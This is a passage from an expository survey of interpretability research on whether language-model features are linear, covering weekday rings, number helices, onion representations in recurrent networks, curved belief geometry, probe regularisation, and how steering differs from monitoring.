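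Park and colleagues prove that one vector can serve all three purposes, but only with a suitable definition of angles. Training doesn't fix the angles, because we can stretch the model's final activations and compensate in the output weights without changing any prediction. They therefore choose a definition that makes concepts perpendicular if they can vary independently, as language and gender can. Lee and colleagues note that this theory covers only the last layer, whereas most probing and steering happen in the middle of the network. A follow-up, *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025), extends the theory to concepts without a natural opposite, such as whether a text is about an animal.

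The fact that features add together also doesn't guarantee that a linear probe can read each one. Suppose "cat" contributes (1, 0) to an activation and "happy" contributes (0.6, 0.8). A probe in the "cat" direction gives 0.6 for a happy text with no cats. The probe (1, −0.75) gives 1 for "cat" and 0 for "happy", so the best direction for reading a feature can differ from the direction that the feature adds.

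Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?*, prove that a model needs more dimensions if its features must be read linearly. Suppose a model stores m features, of which at most k are active at once. If any decoding method is allowed, it needs on the order of k log(m/k) dimensions. With linear reading, it needs nearly k² log m. In both cases the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, so a model whose features are read linearly can still use superposition to store far more features than it has dimensions.

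### Rays on the weekday cone

In July 2024, Chris Olah of Anthropic, who co-wrote *Toy Models of Superposition*, replied to the first version of Engels and colleagues' paper, then titled *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*. He wrote that the definition in Engels and colleagues' paper conflated two claims, that features are one-dimensional and that they add and scale. Olah considers the second claim much more important. In his view, most interpretability work could adapt to multi-dimensional features with little change, but if features didn't add and scale, it would be "back to the drawing board".

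The weekday cone shows how a multi-dimensional feature can scale. If we keep the angle θ at Wednesday and reduce the strength r to zero, the point moves along a straight line to the tip of the cone. Olah calls such a line a ray. Points along Wednesday's ray represent Wednesday at different strengths, and all the rays meet at the tip, where the weekday feature is absent. The tip doesn't have to be at the origin of the activation space, because a constant offset can shift it. Changing the day requires changing θ, which moves the activation to another ray.

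Each ray behaves like an ordinary one-dimensional feature, so a probe or steering vector for "Wednesday" still makes sense. Olah describes the whole shape as something like an infinite, continuous collection of one-dimensional features.

In this picture, addition combines different features, such as the day and the language of the text, but it doesn't have to work for two values of the same feature. On a flat ring, for example, the contributions of Monday and Thursday add up to a short vector pointing halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday.

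Olah also asks what would make the ring one multi-dimensional feature rather than a set of one-dimensional ones. He suggests looking for continuity. If the model represented "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, that would be some evidence for a single feature. Gupta and colleagues found that in Llama 3.1 8B the time of day hardly moves an activation around the ring, so by Olah's criterion the ring in that model looks more like seven one-dimensional features in a circular order. These seven features do behave like rays, since uncertainty about the day moved activations towards the centre along the line from one day's position.

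### Superposition with small subspaces

In the original superposition hypothesis, an activation is a sum of numbers times directions, x = Σ fᵢvᵢ. Engels and colleagues replace this with

x = Σ Vᵢfᵢ

Here fᵢ is a point with one or more coordinates, and the matrix Vᵢ places it in a low-dimensional subspace of the activation space. For a flat weekday ring, V has two columns and f is r(cos θ, sin θ). The hypothesis requires the subspaces of different features to be nearly perpendicular, so that any two unit vectors from different subspaces have a dot product of at most some small δ. Each fᵢ must also be irreducible, meaning that no rotation splits it into parts that are independent or that never occur together.

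The authors consider this a stricter hypothesis than the original. Any multi-dimensional feature can be written as a sum of one-dimensional ones, but the original hypothesis does not specify how strongly those one-dimensional features depend on one another.

The published paper has "One-Dimensionally" in its title, and in a footnote Engels and colleagues agree with Olah that their rings are linear in the sense that each lies in a low-dimensional subspace. They call the rings non-linear only because that subspace has more than one dimension. Yao, Li and Liu also treat the circles for days and months as compatible with linearity in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026).

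The formula of Engels and colleagues allows fᵢ to take any set of values, whereas Olah also requires the whole shape to shrink to zero along rays. The number helix satisfies the formula but fits Olah's requirement poorly.

### The ring, the helix and the map

| Shape | One direction | Adding and scaling | Linear reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekday ring | Breaks it, if the day is one feature | Fits | Fits for the position on the ring, but not for the day number |
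| Number helix | Breaks it | Adds, but has no obvious way to scale | Fits for approximate size and for the position on each circle |
| Place map | Fits, with latitude and longitude as two features | Fits, with each coordinate as its own intensity | Fits roughly |

If the day of the week is one feature, the weekday ring contradicts the claim that each feature has a single direction, because one coordinate does not separate days on opposite sides of the ring. Elhage and colleagues had already noted that linearity depends on what we count as a feature. If we count each of the seven days as a feature, each has its own direction and the claim holds, but the directions for neighbouring days overlap far more than the nearly perpendicular directions of ordinary superposition.

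Some direct evidence suggests that the model adds the ring to other features. Gupta and colleagues found that the preceding text mostly shifts the activations for all seven days together, as we would expect if the model adds a representation of the context to a representation of the day.

A linear map can output the day's coordinates on the ring, but it does much worse at outputting the day number. Lee and colleagues list the ring as a counterexample to the hypothesis that features are linear, yet the ring would satisfy their own proposed definition if we chose its coordinates as the target.

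**The number helix** contradicts the one-direction claim more thoroughly, since its formula has one straight component and four circles. These components do add, because the formula is a weighted sum of them. But scaling the helix changes the number on the straight component and only the intensity on the circles. For example, if we halve the helix's contribution for the number 80, the straight component moves to its value for 40. The circles shrink to half their size but keep their angles, so the period-100 circle still points to 80. The resulting point matches neither 40 nor a weaker 80.

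A model could avoid this conflict by storing the overall strength separately and reading the line relative to it, but Kantamneni and Tegmark's formula has no such term. It is also unclear what strength would mean here, because the token "80" doesn't vary in degree the way a text can be more or less about a bridge.

**The place map** has no such conflict. If latitude is a feature with its own direction, halving Oslo's 60° north should give 30° north, about the latitude of Cairo, and nothing else in the representation contradicts that. The map might instead consist of features for countries and regions, but those could be single directions too, so the one-direction claim would still hold. A circular longitude would contradict the claim, but so far the only hint of one comes from a text-embedding model.

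The case for the map rests almost entirely on linear reading. Nobody has shown that a large language model uses the two coordinates.

### When size gives the position

Adding and scaling do fail in some small recurrent networks. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained GRUs to read up to nine random symbols and then repeat them in order. A GRU is an older type of network that reads one token at a time and keeps all its memory in a single vector.

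Suppose, for simplicity, that the network stores each symbol at a tenth of the size of the one before. After reading C, A, T, its vector is

h = c + 0.1a + 0.01t

where c, a and t are the directions for the three symbols. The largest contribution dominates, so the network outputs C. It then receives C as its next input and removes it from the vector, which leaves A as the largest. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation, because the network has to peel off one layer to reach the next.

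This vector is still a sum, but in the onion the size of each term gives the symbol's position rather than its intensity. The term 0.1a means A in second place, and 0.01a would mean A in third place. On the weekday cone, by contrast, a point's distance from the tip gives the intensity and leaves the day unchanged. The onion also has no fixed direction that represents "the second symbol", because every position uses the same set of directions.

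The researchers tested three accounts of how the networks store the symbols. For each, they trained an intervention to replace symbols in the stored sequence and checked whether the network then repeated the new sequence. The table shows how often this worked for networks with different numbers of dimensions.

| Assumed storage | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A separate subspace for each position | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
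| A separate subspace for each pair of neighbouring symbols | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| The same directions at different sizes | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

In the two smallest networks, only the onion intervention succeeds. It also succeeds in the larger networks, which have linear subspaces, so its success alone doesn't show how a network stores the sequence. Probes of the 64-dimensional networks also support the onion account. Neither a linear probe nor a small neural network could decode the whole sequence at once, but probes that removed one symbol at a time could.

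Lack of space probably explains the difference. Thirty symbols in nine positions would need 270 distinguishable directions, whereas the onion needs only 30.

The onion representation works only if the network recalls the symbols in a fixed order. Csordás and colleagues did not test transformers, but they suspect something similar could occur in them, because large language models also have to fit many features into relatively few dimensions.

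### Curved beliefs about random numbers

A transformer can also depart from simple addition. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution, or bell curve. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched the distribution. The researchers treat this as a belief about the distribution's mean, μ, and its standard deviation, σ, which measures the spread.

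They varied the mean from 300 to 700 with the spread fixed at 100, and the spread from 20 to 200 with the mean fixed at 500. The activations formed two visibly curved paths. Linear probes distinguished nine means with 87% accuracy in the first layer and 99% in the last. But a probe trained to separate means of 300 and 350 did worse on pairs further along the curve, so no single direction works well for the whole range.

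The researchers then steered last-layer activations from a mean of 300 towards 700. Halfway along a straight line between the centroids, the mean was about 500, but the spread was much larger than 100. Moving along the fitted curve instead changed the mean and kept the spread close to 100. Steering along the difference between two probe vectors also widened the distribution. A curved version based on many probes avoided this only for means between about 300 and 500.

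The model also temporarily produces a wide distribution on its own when the numbers in the prompt suddenly switch from one mean to another. The straight path may therefore lead to a state that the model can reach without intervention, but not the one the researchers intended.

Sarfati and colleagues also tested whether the mean and the spread simply add:

c(μ, σ) ≈ c(μ₀, σ₀) + u(μ) + v(σ)

Here c is the average activation for a given mean and spread, and u and v are the changes along the two curves, starting from μ₀ = 500 and σ₀ = 100. This formula predicted positions that were clearly different from the real ones. If the mean and the spread are two features, this result contradicts the claim that features add.

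The bell curve itself suggests a reason. The log-probability of a number x is

log p(x) = x · μ/σ² − x² · 1/(2σ²) + constant

The first term combines the mean with the spread, so even the ideal output doesn't split into a part for μ and a part for σ. It splits into parts for μ/σ² and 1/σ², which might be better candidates for features that add. Sarfati and colleagues leave open whether another decomposition would work.

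We could also keep the hypothesis that features add by treating the mean and the spread as one two-dimensional feature. But if we can enlarge a feature whenever addition fails, no result can count against the hypothesis. This is a good reason to specify the feature in advance, as Lee and colleagues do.

### Directions or shapes as the working unit?

One-dimensional features have several advantages as the basic unit of analysis. Neurons compute weighted sums of activations, and any fixed value on a curve still has a direction that a neuron or a probe can detect. When Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct picks the larger of two numbers, changing its activations along a single direction usually changes its answer, even though its number activations lie on a curve. Seven rays also seem to be enough to describe the weekdays in Llama 3.1 8B, because the model doesn't appear to use the space between them. In such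 cases, describing the activations with a continuous curve adds points that have no known role in the computation.

A list of directions works less well for continuous values. Olah points out that no ray on a continuous shape is privileged, so the list of potential features would be infinite. The list also leaves out which values are close together, which Claude 3.5 Haiku uses when it compares the character count with the line width. A related problem arises when sparse autoencoders spread one curve over many dictionary vectors.

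Directions seem the better starting point for describing a fixed property, such as whether a text mentions a bridge, or a simple ordering. A shape such as a circle or helix is useful when the model's computation depends on how a feature's values relate to one another, or when steering has to pass through intermediate values.

### Choosing a probe by what it changes

Linear probes remain useful, but how researchers fit them matters. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) compared three ways of finding a direction for a person's birth year in Llama-2 7B. Using 8,000 prompts of the form "(name) was born in 19", they replaced one person's value along the direction with a second person's. If the model uses that direction for the birth year, its predicted decade should move to the second person's.

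| Source of the direction | Error in reading the year | Error in the decade after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary linear probe | 0.07 | 13.7 |
| Ridge probe, with a penalty on large weights | 0.25 | 7.1 |
| Distributed alignment search, trained on the swaps | 0.69 | 6.4 |

The errors are mean squared errors, with the year rescaled to a variance of 1 and the predicted decade running from 0 to 9. The ordinary probe read the year best, but swapping along its direction gave an error of 13.7, the same as doing nothing.

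The reason lies in how a probe assigns its weights. For each principal component of the activations, the weight is

w = covariance with the target / (variance + λ/n)

where λ is the strength of the penalty and n the number of examples. An ordinary probe has λ = 0. Suppose a component has a variance of only 0.0001 and, by chance, a covariance of 0.001 with the birth year. The ordinary probe gives it a weight of 10. With λ = 10,000 and n = 8,000, as in the best ridge probe, the weight falls to 0.0008. A component with a variance of 10 and a covariance of 1 keeps most of its weight, which falls only from 0.1 to 0.09.

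Emneby and colleagues fitted and scored the probes on the same prompts, which makes the ordinary probe's reading error look smaller than it would on new prompts. But they found the same problem in a toy transformer where they could include every possible input, so chance correlations in a sample aren't the only cause. They recommend choosing the penalty by how well interventions work rather than by how well the probe reads, which requires knowing what the model should output after the change. Even the direction trained on the swaps removed only about half of the error, so no single direction they found fully controls the predicted decade.

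### Steering and monitoring

A good probe vector isn't necessarily a good steering vector. In the example with "cat" and "happy", the probe (1, −0.75) reads "cat" without interference from "happy". But adding that vector to an activation lowers the reading of the best "happy" probe, (0, 1.25), by 0.94. To add only "cat", we need its own contribution, (1, 0).

Yao and colleagues describe the same difference in terms of units. If we double the numbers along one coordinate, a steering vector's entry there must double, but a probe's weight must halve to give the same reading. Treating the steering vector and the probe as the same vector therefore requires a further assumption about lengths and angles, such as the one Park and colleagues make for the last layer.

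Steering can also have side effects that are easy to miss. Sarfati and colleagues noticed the unwanted change in spread because they measured it along with the mean. If they had checked only the mean, they would have judged the straight-line steering a success.

There is much less evidence on monitoring, since none of these studies built a monitor for a deployed model. The local probes in Llama 3.2 suggest that a detector trained on a narrow range of a curved feature may fail outside that range. In a more extreme case, a linear probe and a small neural network both failed to decode the sequence stored in the small recurrent networks' vectors, even though the networks could repeat it. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the information.
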